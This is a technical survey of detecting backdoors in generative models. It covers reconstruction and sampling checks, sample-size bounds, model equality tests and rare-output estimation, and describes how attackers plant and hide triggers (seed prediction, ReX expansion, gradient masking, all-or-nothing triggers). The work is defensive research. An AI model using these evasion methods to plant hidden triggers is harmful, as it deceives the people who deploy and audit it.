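# Detecting backdoors in generative models from their outputs: reconstruction, sampling and the limits of both

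## What a backdoored generative model is and how its outputs can be checked

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples to produce new images, sounds or texts like them. A backdoor is a secret response that an attacker has built into such a model. The model behaves as users expect on ordinary inputs, but when it receives a secret input, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target. The target might be an offensive picture, an endorsement of a political candidate, or a command that wipes a database. Someone deciding whether the model is fit for use does not know the trigger but can run the model as often as time and money allow, so one natural way to look for a backdoor is to examine the model's outputs.

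### Two generators

StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, takes a list of 512 random numbers and produces a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The user's software draws each number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero, so engineers call the input Gaussian noise. The list $z$ is the latent input, and the generator $G$ turns it into the picture $G(z)$. In the standard description, the same list always gives the same picture, and a different list gives a different face. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which means that its makers trained it against a second program, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

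A language model takes a prompt, which is a piece of text, and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the model computes again. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, accordingly write the probability of a response $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ to a prompt $X$ as a product with one factor per token:

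$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, \dots, Y_1, X).$$

A language model picks its tokens at random, so one prompt can yield many different responses. With the face generator, only the input is random, so the same input always produces the same face.

### Four distributions and two aims

The vocabulary for backdoors in generators owes a good deal to Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*. They describe an attack with four probability distributions. Ordinary inputs follow $P_{\text{sample}}$, for instance the standard normal distribution over lists of 512 numbers. Normal outputs follow $P_{\text{data}}$, for instance the distribution of pictures of human faces. The attacker adds a distribution of secret inputs, $P_{\text{trigger}}$, and a distribution of wanted outputs, $P_{\text{target}}$. An honest generator turns a draw from $P_{\text{sample}}$ into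 a draw from $P_{\text{data}}$, and that is all it has to do. The attacker wants a corrupted generator $G^*$ that meets two conditions:

- fidelity: if $Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$, then $G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}}$;
- stealth: if $Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$, then $G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}}$.

The trigger reliably produces the target, and without the trigger the outputs look normal. In the simplest case there is one trigger and one target picture, and fidelity means that $G^*$ maps the trigger to that picture.

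The target output can look normal. An earlier attack, *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020), sets the last number of the latent input to −100, a value that a normal draw practically never yields, and trains a generator of handwritten digits to respond with only the digits 0 to 4. Each digit is a good output on its own, and only the selection is wrong. Rawat and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a generator meant to supply de-biased data supplies data slanted against a disadvantaged group when triggered. An inspector who looks at such outputs one by one may see nothing wrong. When the target has nothing in common with normal outputs, such as hate speech from a generator of nursery rhymes, the inspector at least knows what would count as evidence of a backdoor.

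Two constraints on the attacker follow from the definitions. Since a generator turns each latent input into exactly one output, the attacker needs at least as many triggers as targets. And if targets and normal outputs do not overlap, perfect stealth requires the triggers to have probability zero under $P_{\text{sample}}$. Triggers need not be extreme values like the −100 above to meet this requirement, because every single point has probability zero under a continuous distribution. An attacker can therefore draw one list of numbers from the normal distribution and use it as the trigger, and an inspector could not pick it out by its appearance.

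*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored language model slightly differently, as a conditional policy: it responds from one distribution if the prompt contains the trigger $T$ and from its baseline distribution otherwise. In language models, the trigger is usually a fragment that works inside many different prompts, and the person who types it may be the victim. Shen and colleagues imagine a voter who asks for advice and happens to include both the word "Asian" and a certain election hashtag. The model recommends a candidate, but when asked the same question without those words, it replies that voting is a personal decision.

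Text-to-image models combine the two cases. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker's aims for these models, but call stealth "usability" and fidelity "specificity". They write that the trigger may produce one fixed image. It may also swap one object for another, insert a patch or alter the style while the rest of the picture follows the prompt, in which case the target is a feature that many different pictures share.

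### Why a test set does not settle the matter

Someone who downloads an image classifier can quickly check it by running it on labelled photographs it has not seen and counting the mistakes. This doesn't work for a generator that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a face, because nobody can say which face a given list ought to produce. Rawat and colleagues point out that the classical notions of generalisation, overfitting and confidence do not carry over to such generators, and that the field lacks the usual validation sets. The most common score for generated pictures, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of them with those of real pictures. But scores of this kind measure ordinary outputs in bulk, and a stealthy attacker takes care to leave those outputs unchanged.

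Even in a classifier, a test set exposes a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger. But a classifier is easier to check because it has few possible outputs. An inspector can go through the labels one at a time and check whether some small pattern, added to any input, forces the classifier to give that label. Sentiment analysis may have only two labels to try. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a language model whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Such a model has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible responses of seven tokens. Pictures are no easier to enumerate, since Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *UFID* that an attacker's target may be any picture of a cat, or any picture that fits an abstract idea such as the erotic.

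### Who trains, who downloads, who inspects

The attack can work because few people train their own generators. StyleGAN reportedly took more than 41 days to train on a Tesla V100, a data-centre processor, and training such a model successfully takes expertise. Rawat and colleagues expect firms without the hardware, data or skill to download a finished model from a public collection, often called a model zoo. An attacker can train a corrupted generator from scratch and upload it there. Tampering with somebody else's good model and uploading the result takes fewer resources, and may not even require the original training data. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes the same route for diffusion models, which are image generators that start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

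The attacker may be someone other than the publisher. Bullwinkel and colleagues add two cases. In one, an attacker plants poisoned documents on the web and an honest developer trains on them. In the other, a benign user accidentally puts poisoned data into a training set. In one threat model from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a provider releases backdoored weights (the numbers that training fixes inside a model), and a developer trains the model further on clean data. The concern is that the backdoor survives this training and could affect people beyond the first customer.

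Ordinary file security measures offer little protection against backdoors. The SafeTensors format guards against model files that run malicious code when loaded, but, as the security survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, it does not address malicious behaviour by the model itself, and the platforms share no standard procedure for verifying a model's integrity. Even a perfect procedure would miss the attack in *DiffusionHijack* (2026), which targets the software that supplies the random numbers and leaves the model's weights bit for bit identical to the official release.

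Whether the trigger reaches the model depends on the random numbers the victim's program draws. An attacker with a confederate inside the victim's firm might set the whole latent input or a few of its elements. Another might only know the seed, the starting value that fixes the sequence of supposedly random numbers. Rawat and colleagues describe how this attacker could work out which list of numbers the program will draw on its $n$th run and make that list the trigger. To make this more likely to work, the attacker can publish the model with sample code that sets the seed.

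Many attackers will have no control over the model's inputs, but Rawat and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of a forbidden output can be damaging enough. They imagine a chief compliance officer who learns that the company's generator can produce, say, illegal images. The officer would have it shut down at once. If the company had used the generator to make training data for other products, it would have to assert that no forbidden output had entered that data. If it could not, it might have to scrap the products and notify its customers. Truong and colleagues describe an attacker who waits until a model is in wide use and then publishes the trigger, so that anyone can make the offending pictures under the company's name.

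The argument is persuasive for shocking targets, but it could also rule out generators without backdoors if the mere ability to produce an output were enough to condemn them. Large generators can reproduce many kinds of pictures unlike their training data if somebody feeds suitable numbers into their inner layers, and Rawat and colleagues mention StyleGAN as an example. A backdoored generator is presumably worse because somebody planted the output on purpose, knows an input that produces it and can choose when to reveal it.

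An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the weights and compute with them. The defender in Rawat and colleagues has white-box access, perhaps some of the training data, and perhaps examples of the feared outputs or a description of their features. This defender does not know the trigger and could not train a replacement model. Rawat and colleagues insist on white-box access because an attacker can hide two generators and a switch behind an interface. The switch selects the malicious generator if the input is on a secret list and the clean one otherwise. Fidelity and stealth are then both perfect, and only someone who can inspect the model itself will see the switch.

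Studies of backdoor detection in language models make different assumptions about what the inspector has. Shen and colleagues assume about twenty harmless prompts and access to the model's probabilities for each next token, which is more than plain black-box access but less than access to the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access to the model files but no knowledge of the trigger or target.

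### Two checks on outputs

The most obvious test is sampling, which Rawat and colleagues call brute-force output inspection. The inspector draws a large number of ordinary latent inputs, runs the generator on each and looks for outputs that do not belong. Drawing the samples requires only black-box access. There are usually too many outputs to check by eye, so the inspector has a computer rank them. If the inspector has examples of the feared output, the samples closest to those come first. If the inspector has training data instead, the samples farthest from it come first. With neither, the inspector can cluster the outputs and look at the outliers. The test relies on the attacker's stealth being imperfect, so that some ordinary inputs, most likely ones near a trigger, give outputs outside the normal range. The chance that a single ordinary draw does so is the detection probability, and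 if it is tiny, the test may need more samples than anyone can draw.

Reconstruction-based inspection starts from the other end, with a suspected output $x$, and searches for a latent input that makes the generator reproduce it. Formally, the inspector looks for

$$\min_{z} \; \lVert G^*(z) - x \rVert_2^2,$$

the smallest squared difference between a generated picture and the suspected one. The search begins at a random $z$. A computer works out the gradient, which tells for each number in the list whether raising it slightly would bring the picture closer to $x$ or take it farther away, then shifts all the numbers a little in the helpful direction and repeats. Because such a search can get stuck, the inspector runs it from several starting points and keeps the best result, the reconstruction distance. If the distance is close to zero, the generator can produce the feared output, and the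 inspector holds an input that proves it. A large distance is harder to read, since either no such input exists or the search missed it, and an attacker can help the search to miss by building the model so that its gradients point nowhere useful (gradient masking).

Computing gradients requires white-box access, but the search can be done without them. *GAN-Leaks* (2019), which used the same kind of search to find out whether a given picture had been in a generator's training data, includes a version that only runs the generator on chosen latent inputs and compares the results. It also reports that gradients allow a more accurate solution, and reconstruction as usually practised depends on them. The usual method also relies on the inspector making a good guess at $x$, whereas the sampling test relies on a mistake by the attacker. For an inspector without an $x$, Rawat and colleagues propose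 measuring distances from average training samples or from random outputs of the generator, which makes the search a general one for anomalies.

### Inspecting a model and inspecting a request

Both checks, as described so far, are used to decide whether a model has a backdoor before anyone uses it. The term "backdoor detection" often also refers to checking individual requests to a model already in use. For example, a company that runs an image generator of uncertain origin as an online service may need to decide whether to return the picture for a given request. Guan and colleagues compare this kind of check to a firewall, which blocks requests that contain a trigger and lets the others through. They distinguish it from Elijah, a tool that examines a diffusion model and decides whether it has a backdoor.

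Someone who inspects individual requests does not need to search all possible inputs for the trigger, because during an attack the request contains it. It is enough to vary the request and see how the outputs change. However, the check must run fast enough not to delay the service, and the inspector may see only the request and the resulting picture, as in the setting of Li and colleagues. The check also covers only the requests inspected, so a generator can pass it on every request for a year and still contain a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

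## How many samples a sampling test needs

Suppose an attacker has hidden one trigger in an image generator whose latent input is 100 numbers, each drawn from the standard normal distribution. A sampling test reveals the backdoor only if a sampled input is close enough to the trigger for the picture to come out wrong. The number of pictures needed depends on the detection probability, $p$.

### What a clean run proves

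One draw gives a normal picture with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them give normal pictures with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one abnormal picture is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled picture, an inspector needs $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or $n = \ln 20 \,/\, {-\ln(1-p)}$. For small $p$ the denominator is very close to $p$, and $\ln 20$ is about 2.996, so the inspector needs about $3/p$ samples. That means about 3,000 pictures for a backdoor that spoils one picture in a thousand, and about three million for one that spoils one in a million.

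The same rule gives an upper bound after a clean run. If a million pictures all look normal, the inspector can exclude, with 95% confidence, detection probabilities above about 3 in a million. The 95% describes the procedure, since a model with a detection probability of 3 in a million would produce a clean run of this size only one time in twenty. It does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be free of backdoors, and a detection probability well below 3 in a million is compatible with the result.

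The rate $p$ measures how often ordinary users activate the backdoor by accident. An attacker who can feed the trigger to the model gets the target whether $p$ is one in a thousand or one in $10^{100}$.

### Why the detection probability is above zero

There is one piece of good news for the inspector. Rawat and colleagues state, as their Proposition 2, that under fairly mild conditions the detection probability cannot be zero. They use the notion of the support of a distribution, which is the smallest closed set that has probability one. For the normal distribution this is the whole space. The conditions are:

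- every trigger lies in the support of the ordinary inputs;
- every target lies at least a distance $\epsilon > 0$ from every normal output;
- the generator $G^*$ is continuous;
- $G^*$ maps every trigger to a target.

They give no proof, but there is a short one. Take any trigger $z^*$. Its output $G^*(z^*)$ is a target, so it lies at least $\epsilon$ from every normal output. Since $G^*$ is continuous, there is a radius $r > 0$ such that every input closer than $r$ to $z^*$ gives an output closer than $\epsilon$ to $G^*(z^*)$. None of these outputs can be normal. Ordinary draws land in this open ball of inputs with positive probability. If they did not, removing the ball from the support would leave a smaller closed set that still has probability one, but the support is by definition the smallest such set. The detection probability is at least the probability of the ball, so it is also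 positive.

The proposition no longer applies if an attacker breaks any of its conditions. A target that looks normal, such as the handwritten digits 0 to 4, leaves no gap $\epsilon$. A model with a hard branch in its code is not continuous. The attacker may also manipulate the input distribution, because the supplier of a generator usually tells the user which distribution to sample from. Rawat and colleagues warn against suppliers who prescribe an unusual one, such as a mixture of many normal distributions, since it may have holes in its support where sampling would miss a trigger.

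Continuity guarantees some radius $r$, but to find how large it is we need to know how fast the output can change. Suppose the generator has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two inputs a distance $s$ apart give outputs at most $Ls$ apart. Then every input closer than $\epsilon/L$ to the trigger gives an output closer than $\epsilon$ to the target, which is therefore abnormal. The detection probability is at least the probability that a sampled input falls in the ball of radius $\epsilon/L$ around the trigger. An attacker will want $L$ to be large near the trigger, so that this ball is small. Rawat and colleagues expect attackers to train for this. In their experiments, pictures generated along a path through a trigger switched abruptly from normal to target and back.

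### How small the neighbourhood is

The probability that an ordinary draw lands within $r$ of the trigger is

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\int_{\lVert z-z^*\rVert<r} e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}\,dz ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the latent input. Take $d = 100$ and put the trigger at distance 10 from the origin, which is about where an ordinary draw of 100 numbers lies. For radius 1, a good approximation is the volume of the ball times the density at its centre. The volume is $\pi^{50}/50!$, or about $2.4\times10^{-40}$. The density is $(2\pi)^{-50}e^{-50}$, about $2.4\times10^{-62}$. The product is about $6\times10^{-102}$.

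| Radius of the ball | Chance that one draw lands in it | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6\times10^{-102}$ | $5\times10^{101}$ |
| 5 | $1.4\times10^{-32}$ | $2\times10^{32}$ |
| 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | about 7 million |

To land within distance 1 of the trigger, a draw has to match it in all 100 numbers, with a typical error of no more than 0.1 in each, and the small chances multiply. Two draws typically lie about 14 apart, so the radius of 10 in the last row covers most of the distance from the trigger to a typical draw, yet a million samples would still all miss more often than not. Even if the attacker puts the trigger at the origin, where the density is highest, the chance of a draw landing within distance 1 is only about $2\times10^{-80}$.

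These balls give only a lower limit for $p$, since the generator may misbehave over a much wider region. But even a wide region can have a tiny probability. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, the trigger has only positive entries, and the attack also affects every other input with only positive entries, which is an unbounded region. Each entry of an ordinary draw is positive with probability one half, so all $d$ entries are positive with probability $2^{-d}$. For $d = 128$, a common choice, this is about $3\times10^{-39}$, and the inspector needs roughly $10^{39}$ samples. Generating them at a billion pictures per second would take about $3\times10^{22}$ years.

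The proposition is therefore less useful to an inspector than it seems, because a value above zero can still be too small to distinguish from zero with any number of samples an inspector could draw.

### Why no cleverer statistic escapes

If the attack is stealthy enough, an inspector who has a million pictures but no abnormal one among them cannot detect it by comparing averages, looking for odd correlations, or training another network to spot subtle traces.

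Suppose that a clean generator $G$ and a backdoored generator $G^*$ give identical outputs except on a set of inputs $A$ that an ordinary draw hits with probability $p$. Take any test that looks at $n$ samples and either raises an alarm or does not. Now imagine running both generators on the same $n$ inputs. If none of the inputs lies in $A$, the two batches of pictures are identical, and the test must give the same verdict on both. The verdicts can differ only if at least one input lies in $A$, so

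$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid G^*]-\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid G]\bigr| \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np .$$

The left side is the test's advantage, meaning how much more often it flags a backdoored generator than a clean one. The argument doesn't depend on what the test computes, so the bound holds for every statistic, even with unlimited computing power. With $p = 2^{-128}$ and a million samples, the advantage is at most about $3\times10^{-33}$. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean generators will therefore correctly flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, which is practically no better than flagging 5% of generators at random.

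The bound assumes that $G$ and $G^*$ agree exactly outside $A$, but in practice an attacker who retrains a generator usually changes its ordinary outputs slightly. Rawat and colleagues measure this change as the average squared difference between the corrupted and original generators' outputs on the same inputs, which would be zero for a perfectly stealthy attack. The change could reveal the attack, but mainly to an inspector who knows what the original outputs looked like.

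### When a trusted copy helps

An inspector with a trusted copy of a face generator may need only one input to detect a change. The inspector gives both models the same latent input, and if the pictures differ by more than rounding error, somebody has changed the suspect model. But an inspector with a trusted copy could just use that copy instead. The comparison is more useful when somebody else runs the model and the customer sees only its outputs.

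Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, consider customers who pay for access to an open language model such as Llama. The provider may have compressed the weights to save money, added a watermark or trained the model further, all without telling anyone. Since even two honest copies will answer the same prompt differently, the customer has to compare distributions. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy and counts, for pairs of responses to the same prompt, the positions at which both have the same token. Write $\bar k_{PP}$ for the average count between two reference responses, $\bar k_{QQ}$ for two responses from the service, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ for one of each. The statistic is

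$$\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ}.$$

The statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If the two models are the same, responses from different sources are on average as similar as responses from the same source, so the statistic is close to zero. Repeating the calculation many times on pairs of samples that both come from the reference shows how large the statistic can get by chance.

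The method needs few samples. In simulations, the test used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, with an average of ten responses per prompt and up to 50 tokens per response. It detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released.

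The fine-tuning results matter more for backdoors. After one pass through a small set of training examples, which took 42 optimisation steps, the test could distinguish the changed model from the original more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. So an attacker who plants a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, without trying to preserve the model's other behaviour, may well leave detectable changes throughout that behaviour.

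However, a customer can't learn from the test why a model has changed, because compression, a watermark and a backdoor all produce the same positive result. A careful attacker can also train the model to keep its ordinary responses as they were, in which case the $np$ bound applies again.

Later tests are less simple but have other advantages. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model on the customer's own machine. The test then finds where the service's token ranks among the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, these ranks are spread evenly. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the discrepancy idea to language models that choose among software tools, and compares how often the service and the reference choose each option in a fixed set of situations. Because the number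 of options is finite, the test can detect any difference in these frequencies "with enough samples".

The number of samples needed to detect a backdoor with a planted trigger depends on how often the auditor's prompts contain the trigger. If none of them do, a perfectly stealthy backdoor doesn't change the output frequencies, and no number of samples is enough. If a prompt contains the trigger with probability $p$, the $np$ bound applies, and the auditor needs on the order of $1/p$ samples. A trusted copy makes a clumsy attack much easier to detect, but it doesn't make the trigger more likely to appear in the prompts.

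### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The inspector may be able to estimate the probability of a rare output without seeing it. Several groups have tried to do this for language models, much as engineers estimate the chance that a dam will overflow without waiting for thousands of floods.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts. For each combination, they looked for tokens that the model ranks first on between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates using about 4.3 billion random prompts, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

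Their most successful methods used importance sampling. The inspector draws prompts from a different distribution $q$ that favours the rare output, and corrects for the favouritism by weighting each prompt $x$. If $D(x)$ is the original probability of the prompt and $M(x)$ is the model's output, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

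where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the token $t$ and 0 otherwise. To construct $q$, Wu and Hilton use gradients to find out which tokens in the prompt raise the score of $t$. The estimate is unbiased, but it can be above zero only if the search actually finds a prompt that produces $t$.

A planted trigger can make this search fail. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, as in these models, and all tokens equally likely, the trigger appears at a given place with probability of about $9\times10^{-15}$. The search can still find it if one correct token raises the score a little and two raise it further. A backdoor that arises from training may behave this way, since nothing prevents the model from responding to a partial trigger. But if the model responds only to the complete trigger, the gradients don't help, the search is no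 better than guessing, and the estimate is zero for both the backdoored model and the clean one.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over prompts often return zero for the rarest tokens even without a backdoor. They prefer to break the rare event into a series of more common ones. A chance of one in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Their method works step by step through the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. This requires internal states that are somewhat closer to the rare output than usual, and a good model of which states occur. Parulekar and Liu fit this model to ordinary activations, and they point out that their estimates are only as good as the fit.

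Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need the search. They recorded the activations just before the last step for $n$ random prompts, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they estimate the probability of $t$ as the share of these that would produce it. The method treats the two parts as independent. They defend this kind of reasoning with the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. There is no known way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but one can still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

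Such an assumption leaves out backdoors, because the attacker has arranged for certain features to have an effect only when they occur together. If the backdoor works through a combination of activations that ordinary prompts never produce, the records may contain no trace of it to recombine. The reasoning behind the $np$ bound also applies to activations. If both models have the same activations on ordinary prompts and the same final step, an estimate based only on those activations and that step will be the same for both.

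The approach of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, works with more realistic models. They start from the observation that a prompt which usually gets a harmless answer may get a harmful one in, say, one attempt out of a thousand. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p_{\text{elicit}}$, and convert it into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}})$. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggest that the fraction of prompts with a score above $s$ falls off in a simple way when $s$ is large:

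$$\log \Pr[\psi > s]\approx a s+b .$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then extended it to predict how bad the worst prompt among tens of thousands would be. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained.

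Now suppose that one prompt in ten million contains a trigger that reliably produces the target. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the fitted line is the same as it would be for a clean model. After a hundred million prompts, the model will have given the attacker's output to about ten people, which the forecast will not have predicted. This is consistent with extreme value theory, which describes the tail only once the sample reaches far enough into it. Jones and colleagues caution that a test set may be too small for that. They also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, but an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it at any time.

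*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The method shifts the model's activations to make it less safe, samples from the altered model, and reweights the responses as above. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But for a prompt without the trigger, a correct estimate for a backdoored model may be just as low as for a clean one.

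All of these methods work best when there is a gradual transition between normal behaviour and failure, because milder or partial failures then help reveal the worst ones. Accidental flaws often have this property, but an attacker has good reason to build a backdoor without such intermediate cases.

### Recognising an abnormal output

The calculations so far hold only if the inspector notices every abnormal output. If a person or program checking the outputs notices only a fraction $s$ of the abnormal ones, the detection probability per sample is $sp$, and the inspector needs $3/(sp)$ samples.

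Near the edge of the ball around the trigger, the generator may produce outputs that are only barely abnormal and need not resemble the target, so they may also be hard to recognise. Suppose the inspector can recognise an output only if it is within $\epsilon/2$ of the target. The Lipschitz argument then guarantees recognisable outputs only in a ball of half the radius. In 100 dimensions, this reduces the probability that a sample lands in the ball by a factor of about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$.

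Clean generators also make mistakes. An image generator with no backdoor will sometimes produce a face with a smeared cheek or a third ear. If this happens once in a thousand pictures, a million samples will contain about a thousand malformed faces. A backdoor with a detection probability of 3 in a million would add about three more, and the inspector would have to distinguish them from the ordinary errors.

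For language models, Angell and colleagues show how common such false leads can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The lowest such figure among the five models was 17.9%, for Olmo-3-7B. An inspector who treated any harmful response as evidence of a backdoor would have suspected all five models.

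Wu and Hilton recommend defining the forbidden output so narrowly that a model could not produce it by accident. A stop sign from a face generator would qualify, and so would one exact sentence from a language model. But the inspector must already have a good idea of what the attacker wants to write such a definition.

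## Both checks on small image generators with one planted picture

Rawat and colleagues tried both checks on three small image generators after planting a single picture in each. The first is a GAN for handwritten digits, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The second is a GAN for tiny colour photographs, trained on the 60,000 pictures of CIFAR10, each 32 by 32 pixels. The third is a variational autoencoder for digits. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a picture. The decoder can serve as a generator on its own. All three generators take 100 numbers from the standard normal distribution as their latent input.

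The planted picture is an icon of a devil's face. Rawat and colleagues chose it because it is so unlike a digit or a photograph that a clean generator could not easily produce it. Each trigger was an ordinary random draw of 100 numbers, and they repeated each attack with five different triggers.

### How the attacks differ

Their paper discusses several ways to plant the picture, which leave different traces.

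- In data poisoning, the attacker adds copies of the devil to the training pictures and trains as usual. The finished generator should then produce the devil about as often as it occurs in the data. Rawat and colleagues needed a share of at least 10% before the attack worked reasonably well. At that rate, an inspector has a 95% chance of seeing the devil within about 30 samples.
- BAAAN, the attack by Salem and colleagues, trains a GAN with two discriminators. One judges the outputs for ordinary inputs, and the other judges the outputs for inputs with the trigger. The finished generator has a normal architecture.
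- TrAIL ("training with adversarial loss") trains a generator from scratch and adds a penalty if the trigger does not give the devil. The architecture is again normal.
- ReD ("retraining with distillation") starts from a finished generator and retrains it to give the devil on the trigger and its old outputs on everything else. The architecture stays the same, but an inspector who had the original generator would find small differences in the ordinary pictures.
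- ReX ("retraining with expansion") leaves the original weights alone and adds new units beside the old ones, in these experiments enough to double the internal layers. Old and new units do not feed into each other until the last expanded layer, which adds up their signals. An inspector who reads the weights will find blocks of zeros where the missing connections would be.

Only data poisoning does much harm to the ordinary pictures. For the digit GAN, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) is 7.7 without a backdoor, 9.7 with BAAAN and 7.9 with TrAIL. It is about 7.0 with ReD and ReX, slightly better than the clean generator's score.

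### The two measurements

For the sampling test, Rawat and colleagues drew a million ordinary latent inputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and recorded how close the best of the resulting pictures came to the devil $x$:

$$\text{Closest1M}=\min_{1\le i\le 10^6}\lVert G^*(z_i)-x\rVert_2^2 .$$

ReconD is the reconstruction distance to the devil. Rawat and colleagues searched for it from five random starting points with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each variable. When there are several triggers, they report the largest distance, assuming an attacker would pick the trigger that makes the search hardest.

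The table also gives the squared distance between the devil and what the generator produces on the real trigger. An inspector cannot measure this distance, but it shows that a perfect search would find an output at least this close to the devil.

| Generator | Attack | Distance at the trigger | Closest1M | ReconD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit GAN | none | – | 1820.4 | 820.64 |
| | BAAAN | 0.143 | 1824.3 | 0.0814 |
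| | TrAIL | 0.156 | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| | ReD | 0.008 | 1814.1 | 0.0021 |
| | ReX | 0.407 | 1814.1 | 815.51 |
| Digit autoencoder | none | – | 1756.9 | 961.12 |
| | TrAIL | 1.9957 | 1792.2 | 0.3733 |
| | ReD | 0.0419 | 1760.0 | 0.0274 |
| | ReX | 0.5094 | 1756.9 | 0.0238 |
| CIFAR10 GAN | none | – | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
| | BAAAN | 1.023 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| | TrAIL | 2.261 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| | ReD | 0.0029 | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
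| | ReX | 0.0030 | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

These distances are squared errors summed over all pixels. The digit GAN's images have 784 pixels, so a distance of 821 means an average squared error of about 1 per pixel, while 0.002 means about 0.000003 per pixel, which is too small to see.

None of the million samples looked like the devil. In most rows, the nearest sample is about as far from the target as it is for the clean generator. The three exceptions are TrAIL on both GANs and BAAAN on CIFAR10, where some samples evidently moved part of the way towards the target. But an inspector would learn little from a distance of 337 without knowing that the clean generator's was 1078. Finding no match in a million samples also rules out only per-sample detection probabilities above about 3 in a million.

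Reconstruction separates most of the backdoored generators from the clean ones by a wide margin. ReconD is below 0.6 in nine of the eleven backdoored rows and at least 263 for every clean generator. Reconstruction fails in the other two rows, which are ReX on the two GANs.

In several rows, the search found an input that reproduces the planted picture more closely than the trigger does. For the autoencoder with ReX, the trigger produces the devil with an error of 0.51, while the search found an input with an error of 0.02. The inspector may therefore find a different input from the attacker's. That input still proves that the generator can produce the devil, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger, and blocking it would not close the backdoor.

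### Why a search finds what sampling misses

A random draw produces the devil only if it lands almost exactly on the trigger, whereas a search can begin at any point from which descent leads there. Such starting points seem to be common, judging by the numbers in the table.

Suppose that a search from one random starting point succeeds with probability $q$. With five independent starts, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^5$. For the digit GAN with ReD, the worst result over all five triggers was 0.002, so the search succeeded for every one of them. The probability of this is

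$$\bigl(1-(1-q)^5\bigr)^5,$$

which is below 5% if $q$ is less than about 0.15. If $q$ is roughly the same for each trigger, it is therefore probably at least 0.15. By comparison, a random draw has practically no chance of landing near such a trigger. The search is also cheap. Even with 10,000 steps from each starting point, it would evaluate the generator only 50,000 times, a twentieth of the million runs in the sampling test.

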